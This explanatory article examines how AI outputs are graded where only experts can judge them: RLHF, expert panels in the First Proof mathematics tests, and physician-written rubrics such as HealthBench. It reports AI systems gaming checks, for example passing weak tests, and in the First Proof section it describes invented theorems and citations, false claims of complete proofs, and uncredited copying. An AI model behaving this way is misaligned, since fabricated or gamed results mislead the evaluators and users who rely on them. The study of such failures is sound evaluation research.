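# Keeping human experts in the evaluation of AI where expert judgment is the only ground truth

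## What it means for expert judgment to be the only ground truth

To evaluate an AI system, someone compares its output with the ground truth, which is a reference verdict on whether that output is good. The ground truth is easy to get for a sum or a game of chess, because an answer key or the rules of the game supply it and a program can do the comparison. Most legal memos, treatment plans and designs for large software systems have no answer key, and neither does a good deal of research mathematics, so a qualified person has to give the verdict.

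Until recently, as Huyen explains in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, human experts were the final judges of many AI models. A fraud-detection model, for example, counted as good if it matched professional fraud analysts. The analysts could label a batch of transactions in advance, and developers could score the model against those recorded judgments. Huyen sees two problems with relying on experts. They are often too expensive or too slow, which is why many people turned to AI in the first place, and models now outperform them on some tasks. Most people who can tell when a first grader's arithmetic is wrong cannot do the same for doctoral-level mathematics. The evaluation gap is the difference between what AI systems can produce and what anyone can reliably judge.

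### The evaluation chain

In an evaluation, a model produces a piece of work, a grader assigns it a grade, and then someone uses the grade. The grader may be an expert, a panel of experts, a test program, another language model, or an event such as a patient's recovery. Developers use grades to compare models and to train them. Hospitals, law firms and regulators use grades to decide whether to approve a system, or a single output, for real use.

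The harm from a grading mistake depends on how the grade is used. The mistake shifts a ranking when the grade is used for measurement, and reaches a client or a patient when the grade is used to approve work. Mistakes are arguably most harmful in training, because training reinforces whatever earns a high grade, which can include errors the grader doesn't notice.

Taking the expert out of the grading step does not necessarily remove expert judgment from the evaluation, because people may have done the judging earlier. When a test program does the grading, for example, somebody wrote it and decided what it should test. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods that use less and less human input, distinguishes two forms this earlier judgment can take. It survives in the known solution that came with the task when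 a program compares answers with that solution, and it becomes a reusable evaluator when a model learns to grade from human judgments.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known way of building such an evaluator. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher score, called the reward, which here comes from people's comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method on Atari games and simulated robots, aiming at tasks that a person can recognize as well done but cannot demonstrate. Their raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and about an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method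 to the language model GPT-3 in three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning pushed GPT-3 toward outputs that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the imitation stage. The penalty guards against over-optimization, in which further training keeps raising the score while real quality stops rising or falls. If r is the score, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is modeled as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores give a 50% chance and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only differences in score matter in this formula, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out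 that comparisons therefore cannot determine the scores themselves. For example, a reward model can learn that one treatment plan is better than another without learning whether either is safe.

The method is attractive because it needs little human feedback. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Neither those raters nor the contractors who ranked GPT-3's answers were specialists, but when the output is a cancer treatment plan, the rater has to be someone who can judge such plans.

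### Why Go is different

Go needs no raters. AlphaZero, the program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random play and was given only the rules. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value v, its estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and choose moves for both sides. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z from the final position: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then reduces the squared error (z − v)² and shifts the network's move probabilities toward the moves the search selected. The program plays again with the improved network, and the cycle repeats for 700,000 training steps.

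Of these quantities, only z is an evaluation from outside the program, and the rules of the game determine it instantly, without error and without human effort. With z as its only outside feedback, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

Huyen observes that the result of a chess game is easier to judge than the strength of a single move. AlphaZero's training used each game's result, z, to teach the network about every position in that game, so no one had to judge individual moves. In professional work, someone usually has to judge a single decision whose final outcome is far off or never comes. A clear signal in one game also doesn't help much in another. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, even though the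 same algorithm can learn either.

In some useful work, as in Go, a program can check whether the result is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists domains where this check can serve directly as the reward: mathematics through proof checkers such as Lean, code through unit tests, factual questions through database lookup, and games through the win or loss. Even in these domains, a model may find a wrong answer that passes the check, for example by exploiting weak test cases. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading by written criteria, standard training on such checks fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify whether the work is correct.

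Four pieces of work are not on the list, or are only partly on it. A lawyer's memo advises a client that a contract clause is unenforceable, but the dispute may settle before any court rules on the clause. A patient may die despite a sound treatment plan or recover despite a careless one, so a single outcome is weak evidence about the plan. A rule can't score a mathematician's proof in ordinary prose unless someone first rewrites it in a formal language. The faults in a software architect's design for a payment system will appear when traffic grows or the company enters a new country, and by then nobody can observe how the design the company rejected would have performed under the same conditions.

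### Four reasons a verdict may need an expert

At least four different things can prevent an automatic check in these cases, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes nobody can write the criteria down completely. A senior engineer can sense a problem in a design before being able to name it. Huyen gives the example of being asked to write a good essay, which leaves open what "good" means. A rubric, a written list of criteria with points, captures the part of the judgment that its author could put into words. A task can still have an objective outcome even if its criteria can't be fully written down. Nobody can fully specify what makes a Go move good, but the game has a clear winner, and AlphaZero learned to play good moves from the results of its games.

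In other cases the criterion is clear but the outcome comes late. Whether a patient is alive in five years is an objective fact, but a developer who wants to train a model this month cannot use it. The expert's verdict is then a forecast, which can in principle turn out to be right or wrong.

The standard for a correct answer can also change. When a court overturns a precedent or a medical society revises a guideline, answers that used to be correct become wrong, and the stored labels are out of date. This problem grows over time, so someone who follows the field has to keep making new judgments.

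Informed people also disagree. The contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues had passed a screening test, yet they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time when grading fairly everyday requests. A separate group that had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Adding graders helps when the disagreement comes from mistakes, but if two oncologists disagree because one puts more weight on length of life and the other on comfort, a larger panel will measure the disagreement without removing it. The idea of a single ground truth then starts to look doubtful.

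Most real tasks mix several of these. The comparison of the four fields below is rough, and its times are order-of-magnitude estimates from ordinary experience of each field, not measurements.

| Field | What a machine can check | What only an expert can judge | How long the real outcome takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and whether the result matters | No later event settles it; an error can sit unnoticed for years |
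| Law | Whether the cited cases exist and the quotations match | Whether the argument applies the authorities correctly and suits the client | Months to years; never, if the parties settle |
| Medicine | Doses against listed limits, known drug interactions | Whether the plan fits this particular patient | Days for some acute illness, years for much chronic disease |
| Software architecture | Whether the code runs, passes its tests and meets a load target | Whether the design will stay workable as needs change | Months to years of operation |

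The word "only" in the third column describes present practice. Whether it has to stay that way is a matter of open dispute.

### The case for keeping people in the chain

Ahmad Al-Dahle, the chief technology officer of Airbnb, argued in a guest essay that VentureBeat published in May 2026 that it does have to stay that way, at least for now. The essay is an executive's opinion piece and reports no study of his own. Its argument goes roughly like this:

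1. If AI systems are to keep improving at knowledge work, they need either a reliable way of improving themselves or human evaluators who can catch their errors.
2. Self-improvement worked in Go because the environment is stable and the reward is clear. The rules are complete and permanent, and every game ends in a win or a loss.
3. Knowledge work has neither property. Legislatures pass new laws, a legal strategy that worked in 2022 may fail once a jurisdiction changes its interpretation, and it may take years to learn whether a diagnosis was right.
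4. So humans have to stay in the evaluation chain and keep teaching the models.
5. People acquire the judgment to evaluate by doing junior work, such as document review, first-pass research and code review. Models now do that work.
6. So the next generation of would-be experts is not acquiring the judgment that evaluation will need.

In support of step 4, Al-Dahle argues that a rubric contains only what its author knew to measure, so a model trained hard against it becomes good at satisfying the rubric, which is not the same as being right. He grants that having models grade other models against rubrics, as they already can, reduces the need for human evaluators. His one figure for step 5 is that hiring of new graduates at major technology companies has fallen by half since 2019. In his bleakest scenario, organizations stop needing mathematicians from day to day, so people stop becoming mathematicians,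 and nobody notices for perhaps a decade because models that learned from the old experts' work still score well on benchmarks.

The essay's Go passage contains one error. It credits self-play for move 37, the famous surprise in the 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, while describing how AlphaZero learned without human data. An earlier program played that match. Silver and colleagues list it separately as AlphaGo Lee, and it began by learning from records of human games. The contrast between Go and knowledge work still holds.

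The list contains two independent claims. Steps 1 to 4 are about demand, and the claim is that AI development needs human evaluators. The reasoning is that people must supply the signal because it is not perfect, but a noisy, delayed signal might still be good enough to learn from. Steps 5 and 6 are about supply, and they assume that nothing else can replace entry-level work as training.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument with a formal economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. Growth is therefore limited by "human verification bandwidth", the scarce capacity to check what machines have done. They call Al-Dahle's supply problem the "Missing Junior Loop", and add a second way expertise is lost, in which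 senior professionals turn their own know-how into training data for the systems that replace them. These conclusions are theoretical and depend on the assumption that verification stays expensive.

### The case against

The opposite view is that models will learn to judge without people, and that expert verdicts are part of what holds them back. Its best-known statement is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by Silver and Sutton (2025). They use the term "human prejudgement" for an expert's rating of a model's proposal before anyone has tried it. They argue that a model that learns from such ratings cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They want rewards to come from consequences, such as resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and tensile strength for a system that designs materials. People can still give feedback,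 but mainly as part of the environment. On this view, someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty gives a better signal than an expert who judges the recipe.

Silver and Sutton respond to each of the four obstacles. Consequences can carry information that nobody wrote into a rubric. For late outcomes, they propose agents that learn over months or years in one continuous stream and use an internal model to predict the effects of their actions. Continual learning would let an agent follow a changing standard. Where people disagree, they propose fitting the reward to each user's goals and correcting it with that user's feedback. They point to AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

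Investors have taken the idea seriously. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, as Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026).

Some researchers go further and take the reward from the model itself, for instance from how confident it is or how often its sampled answers agree. Yang and colleagues divide the field into five levels. At the lowest, a person judges every instance, and at the highest, which they call idealized, the model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together. They still leave people to set objectives and safety limits and carry out independent audits, and they warn that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it rests on less independent evidence.

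The two camps are closer on some tasks than their language suggests. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", and law is a good example. The environment that eventually rewards or punishes a legal memo is a court, and its feedback is a judge's opinion, which is also an expert judgment but comes later and with more at stake.

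## Grading by expert panels

When no program can grade the outputs, the most direct substitute is a panel of experts who grade the same outputs independently, usually without knowing who produced them.

A panel usually works in five steps. The organizers remove names from the outputs so that a grader who admires one company's model cannot favor it. They match graders to outputs by specialty, because a knot theorist may miss an error in a proof about random heat flow. Each grader writes down a verdict before hearing anyone else's, so that the first or most senior person to speak cannot sway the rest. Where verdicts differ, the organizers settle them by discussion, majority vote, bringing in another grader or leaving the decision to an editor. Finally, they report how often the graders agreed. That figure should come from the verdicts recorded before any discussion, because discussion itself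 increases agreement.

### Measuring disagreement

A raw percentage overstates how well graders agree, because two people who hand out grades at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 75% of a model's answers and each passes 70% of them. If they graded at random at those rates, both would pass an answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raw agreement of 75% is not unusual; the contractors who ranked GPT-3's answers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed about as often.

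Kappa can also mislead when graders pass nearly every answer. Two graders who each pass 95% of answers and agree on 92% get a kappa of only about 0.16, so it is safer to report both kappa and the percentage agreement.

Disagreement on this scale greatly affects a measured score. In the case of 75% agreement, both graders pass 57.5% of the answers, both fail 17.5%, and they split on the remaining 25%. The model scores 57.5% if a pass requires both graders, 70% if either one grades alone, and 82.5% if one grader's pass is enough.

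If each answer is either right or wrong, and graders err independently and are equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers, 75% agreement means that each grader is wrong about 15% of the time. (The chance that exactly one of two graders errs is 2e(1 − e), which equals 25% when the error rate e is about 0.146.) A model that was always right would then score about 85%, and one that was always wrong would score about 15%. A true gap of ten points between two models would shrink to about seven.

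If graders each err 15% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of three is wrong about 6% of the time and a majority of five about 2.5%. The gain is smaller when graders share mistakes. If a tenth of the answers contain something that fools every grader, and the graders err independently on the rest just often enough to keep each one's total error at 15%, a majority of three is wrong about 11% of the time. Adding graders can't bring that below 10%. Yet the raw agreement between any two graders is 91%, up from 75% when all their mistakes were independent. Because shared mistakes raise agreement, high agreement is weak evidence that the panel is right.

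Professionals can disagree substantially in practice. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015) compared 6,900 diagnoses, 60 from each of 115 US pathologists, with the consensus of three specialists. The diagnoses matched the consensus 75% of the time overall and 96% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a noncancerous abnormality that raises the risk of cancer. The three specialists were unanimous on only 75% of the cases before they conferred, so they settled the reference diagnoses for the rest by discussion.

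Peer reviewers show similar disagreement. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees separately review the same 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of them, about 26%. Since each committee accepted only roughly a quarter of the papers, kappa was only about 0.3. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Some of the disagreement is probably due to carelessness, and some comes from reviewers' different ideas of what makes a paper important.

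### First Proof, batch 1: no formal grading

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a paper on peer review and machine-checked proof, argues that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee when a proof is long. This limits panels even in mathematics, which ought to suit them better because a proof is either correct or it isn't. An editor who sends out a manuscript implicitly asks five questions, including whether the argument is correct and whether the exposition is adequate, and journals have never needed to separate them.

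First Proof is the fullest test of a panel grading AI-written mathematics. In this project, mathematicians pose research problems that they have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten questions in *First Proof* in February 2026. Each question came from the research of one of the eleven mathematicians involved, who had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The mathematicians posted encrypted answers, invited anyone to try the questions, and published the answers on February 13.

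Abouzaid and colleagues set no formal grading scheme. Some other benchmarks require a number or a formula, which a program can compare with the answer key. A research question may have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so a submission may be right even if it looks nothing like the author's solution. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human expert has to assess the submissions at present.

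OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and shared the results on February 14. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated February 20, the company wrote that it had initially believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but concluded it was wrong after reading the official commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians. It gave five other proofs a high chance of being correct, and several more were still under review. Even with mathematically trained staff, feedback from outside experts and, by then, the authors' own solutions, OpenAI could not say how many of its ten proofs were right.

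It was also unclear how much of the work the model had done alone. OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts commented, and, for some problems, picked the best of a few attempts. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organizers found some of the submitted solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". They decided to run the next test themselves and pay for proper refereeing.

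### Batch 2: thirty referees and 39 proofs

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems for *First Proof Second Batch*, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They kept only problems that several leading models had failed in preliminary tests, so the scores do not measure how well AI does on an average research question. A human referee first checked each author's own solution. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times, break up the work and check it.

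The problems' authors suggested referees, and after several rounds of invitations the organizers had 30, three for each problem. The organizers gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and assigned two or three referees to each, with more for the intricate ones. There were 39 solutions instead of 40 because server errors at OpenAI left one harness, ProofCouncil, without an answer to problem 6. The referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. They could ask one another mathematical questions for clarification but had to reach their own verdicts. An editorial board then turned their recommendations into one decision per proof.

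The scale had four levels. "Essentially flawless" meant that any complaints were only stylistic, and "minor revisions" meant a few errors that were easy to correct. "Major revisions" meant a flaw that would take significant work to fix, and "reject" meant that the strategy was not clearly salvageable. The top two levels counted as a pass. Some referees asked where "minor" ended and "major" began, so the organizers gave them a practical rule for proofs with a mathematical error or gap. The revision was minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the problem so fully that nobody would need to review the correction.

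| System in batch 2 | Flawless | Minor | Major | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 proofs, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven" problems. The uncertainty comes from ProofCouncil's lost answer. The organizers thought it would plausibly have been flawless, because ProofCouncil used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its main model and had done at least as well as that model on every other problem. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and earned one more pass. UCLA's harness cost even more but earned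 no additional passes. Momus was the only system built on a Google model, and its developers reported technical faults that corrupted part of its run, so its score is weak evidence of the underlying model's ability.

The time a problem had taken its authors did not reliably predict whether an AI system would solve it, so someone had to read the proofs to find out. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months of serious effort on problem 6, but two systems produced essentially flawless proofs of it. Larry Guth estimated that problem 4 took him about two weeks, at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

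### What the referees found

The systems tended to work out the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but treat the hardest step only briefly. They often wrote that this step followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain the result.

On Guth's problem, for instance, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers and easily deduced the answer from it. The paper has no such theorem. The system had invented one essentially equivalent to the statement it was supposed to prove, and all three referees noticed. On problem 10, Momus made up a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the required generality. UCLA's proof for problem 3 relied on a false lemma, and the reviews include an explicit counterexample.

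ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof of Problem 5, which concerned a heat equation with random noise. At the crucial step, it cited a known result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning it can fail on a set of measure zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. The editors remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. A panel of good mathematicians from other fields might well have passed the proof, and a majority vote would not have helped, since they would probably all have missed the same error.

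The referees also found borrowing without credit. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently settled, and three systems solved it by following his published proof. ProofCouncil adapted parts of that proof line by line, including the labels on the points, and never cited the paper. A journal would probably have rejected a human submission immediately for this. The proof passed here because the organizers had told referees to grade any correct and comprehensible solution "minor revisions" or better, however bad its citations or exposition. UCLA's solution to problem 7 also passed, although its reviewers agreed that it did not meet publication standards.

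Disagreements among the referees were mostly mild. On problem 1, one referee called ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions. The hardest case was ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8, which depended on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it. They came up with some ideas but judged that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether the attempt called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected it.

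None of the editors' summaries describes a split over whether a proof should pass, which is far better agreement than the pathologists or the conference committees reached. This is presumably partly because mathematical correctness leaves less room for taste. But the referees also sat together, discussed the mathematics and got guidance from the same editors, so their verdicts lacked the independence that the majority-vote calculation requires.

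### Batch 3: negative marks

The batch 2 scale did not reward a system for admitting failure. On Guth's problem, ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. The editors rejected its answer and gave the same verdict to the answer built on an invented theorem. Yet a confident false proof takes a referee longer to reject than an honest partial answer, because the referee has to keep reading until they find the mistake.

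First Proof changed the scoring for its third batch, in October 2026. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with plagiarized ideas no longer had to receive a single compromise grade (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). The correctness scale runs from −1 to 1. A proof counts as correct at 0.5 or above, and a problem that a system declines scores zero (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). First Proof said in a press release on the results that it had introduced negative scores so that systems would give no answer rather than a wrong one (First Proof, 2026).

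Negative marks save referees' time by discouraging the submission of proofs that are unlikely to be correct. In a simplified version, a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and a blank earns nothing. If a system estimates that its proof has a probability p of being correct, its expected score from submitting it is p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 1, the system should submit only proofs it estimates are more likely right than wrong. Without a penalty, any proof with a nonzero chance of being correct is worth submitting, and the referees have to read them all.

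The penalty for a wrong proof can be matched to the effort of reading. If the effort of reading a proof equals a fraction r of the value of a correct one, the referees should want to see only proofs with p above r, and the penalty that produces this is c = r / (1 − r). A penalty of one point is therefore appropriate when r is one half. If r were one tenth, the penalty would be one ninth of a point.

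Five systems took part. The table adds a column of net scores for the simplified rule with c = 1. First Proof calculates its own scores differently, by averaging the referees' marks and allowing values in between.

| System in batch 3 | Submitted | Correct | Net score if every miss cost one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | +8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10 | 7 | +4 |
| Siege (Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5.5) | 5 | 3 | +1 |
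| MerLean | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Humanize (on the open-weight Kimi K3) | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Siege was the only system to decline any problems. It produced fewer correct proofs than MerLean, an academic harness built on OpenAI models, but 60% of the proofs it submitted were correct, against 40% of MerLean's. Which is more useful depends on whether the reader's time is scarce. However, the penalty works only on a system that can estimate its chances of being correct. Humanize submitted ten proofs, all with major errors.

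First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch, though for ProofCouncil this is true only if the answer lost to server errors in June counts as a success. Computing costs fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra, while Humanize's failed run cost about $2,000. Separate scores for citations and exposition showed weaknesses even in the good systems. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

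### How many outputs a panel can grade

About 30 specialists met for two days to referee each batch, which comes to about 60 referee-days per batch. The June panel graded 39 proofs, at about 1.5 referee-days each, and the October panel graded 45, at about 1.3 each. These figures exclude the time spent finding referees and the several days the editors needed afterward.

Grading a proof took $1,300 to $1,500 of expert time, assuming a rate of $1,000 a day. (First Proof gave its batch 2 referees modest research funding, so they in effect donated some of that time.) The bare OpenAI model wrote its proofs for about $12 each in June and less than $4 each in October. Grading a proof therefore cost over a hundred times as much as producing it in June, and over three hundred times as much in October. Catalini, Hui and Wu assume this pattern in their economic model, although two meetings of the same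 planned length are thin evidence for a trend.

A single famous result can attract outside checkers. This happened in May 2026 with OpenAI's result on the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Checking is harder to arrange for results in bulk. On one day in October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14. At First Proof's rate, a panel would need 500 to 570 referee-days to grade them all. That estimate is probably too low, because First Proof's referees read up to five proofs of the same problem and had to get to know it only once. If each problem needed three specialists for two days each, the total would be about 2,200 referee-days, or ten years of one person's work.

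How much a panel can grade depends heavily on what it has to read. If 30 graders each read 60 biopsies, as each of Elmore's pathologists did, they could give 600 biopsies three readings each. In a two-day meeting, a panel of 30 seems able to grade roughly 40 to 50 research proofs in total, at about a dozen pages each.

With so few outputs, luck also affects the ranking. A system that can solve 70% of problems like First Proof's would get five to nine right on a set of ten about 90% of the time, so the two-problem gap between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance. Halving that sampling error would take 40 problems and, with three referees each, 120 specialists.

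## Rubrics written by experts

Experts who write a rubric do most of their work before any model has answered, whereas a panel must spend time on every new output. For each question, the experts write criteria for what a good answer should contain and avoid, and assign positive or negative points to each one. A language model acting as the grader, called a model judge, then reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met.

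The method relies on the fact that checking a criterion usually takes less expertise than choosing it. It takes medical training to know that someone on the blood thinner warfarin should generally avoid ibuprofen. Once a physician has written that down, almost anyone can see whether an answer includes the warning, and the same criterion works for every later model that answers the question.

### HealthBench

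OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known medical benchmark of this kind, in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 realistic conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that the doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The model under test replies to the user's last message in each conversation, and another model, GPT-4.1, grades the reply against the criteria. A criterion can add up to 10 points or carry a penalty.

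The score is a fraction:

score = (points of all criteria met, including negative points) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a user writes that their father, who takes warfarin, hit his head and now has a headache, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen. The criteria below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says he needs emergency assessment now, because he may be bleeding inside the skull | +10 | No | 0 |
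| Advises against ibuprofen | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Lists warning signs, such as vomiting or confusion | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks when he hit his head | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Says it is fine to wait until tomorrow | −7 | Yes | −7 |

The answer earns 11 of 28 possible points, or 0.39. Without the false reassurance it would earn 18 points, or 0.64, and it would still omit the one piece of advice that might save the man's life. A two-sentence answer that sent him to the emergency department and warned against ibuprofen would also earn 18 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of adding up points, because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. One remedy is to combine criteria that must all be met into a single item. If the first two criteria formed one 18-point item, the answer without the false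 reassurance would drop to 10 points, or 0.36, and the two-sentence answer would keep its 0.64.

The score also depends on the judge's marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared three newer model judges with human experts on individual criteria in medicine and science (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The judges scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". These scores are within the range the paper cites for agreement between human graders on HealthBench and a similar benchmark. A model judge can therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, but many marks are still disputed.

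Physicians may also disagree about which criteria belong in the rubric. The HealthBench Consensus subset keeps only 34 criteria, each validated by at least two physicians. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 88.7 out of 100 on this subset and GPT-5 in thinking mode scored 95.7. On the full benchmark, they scored 32.0 and 67.2. Much of the gap between the models on the full benchmark therefore seems to come from criteria that did not go through this validation.

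### The 2026 successor

HealthBench no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks, ran eight models on it and dropped it because the standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points. The index instead uses HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, which has 525 cases based on questions that clinicians bring to a chatbot. Three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly revised each rubric, according to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, and OpenAI deliberately chose cases that were difficult for its own models.

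The new benchmark also corrects for length, because a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the adjusted score as s − 0.0000294 × (L − 2000), where s is the ordinary score and L is the answer's length in characters. Every 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by about 1.5 points out of 100, and answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The medical model KMed-31B, whose answers averaged about 4,400 characters, lost roughly 7 points, for an adjusted score of 43.1. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3,100 characters and lost about 3 points, for an adjusted score of 59.1.

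On the leaderboard in Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, answers written by physicians score 43.7, GPT-5.4 scores 48.1 and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scores 59.0. The software company Vellum lists GPT-6 Astra at 63.4. A physician writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows, and a rubric may take points off for that, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that these systems give better advice than doctors.

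One advantage of rubrics is that they show where models gain and lose points. The ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed* had a median score on HealthBench Professional of 69.1 for patient communication, but only 47.0 for medical calculation and 48.8 for safety and ethics. The communication and calculation figures are rough because each is based on at most 34 cases.

### From grading to training

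Once a model can grade answers, developers can also use its scores as a reward. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this idea to constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022. The researchers wrote a short list of principles and had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers using them. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model chose which of two answers better followed a principle, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. The model's choices replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

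In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues gave each training question its own weighted checklist, whereas a constitution applies the same principles to every question. A judge uses the checklist to score several of the model's answers to the question, and those scores serve as the reward. In medicine and science, this worked better than asking a judge for an overall rating.

Researchers often have a model derive training rubrics from a reference answer instead of having experts write them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that this assumes the derived rubrics are about as informative as ones written by experts. *RubricBench* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Judges that wrote their own rubrics were worse at predicting human preferences than the same judges with human-written rubrics, and more computing time did not close the gap.

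### Over-optimization against a rubric

When a model trains against a rubric, its score can rise for two bad reasons. The judge may give credit the rubric does not allow, or the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, using machine-generated rubrics. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as reference judges and had no influence on the training.

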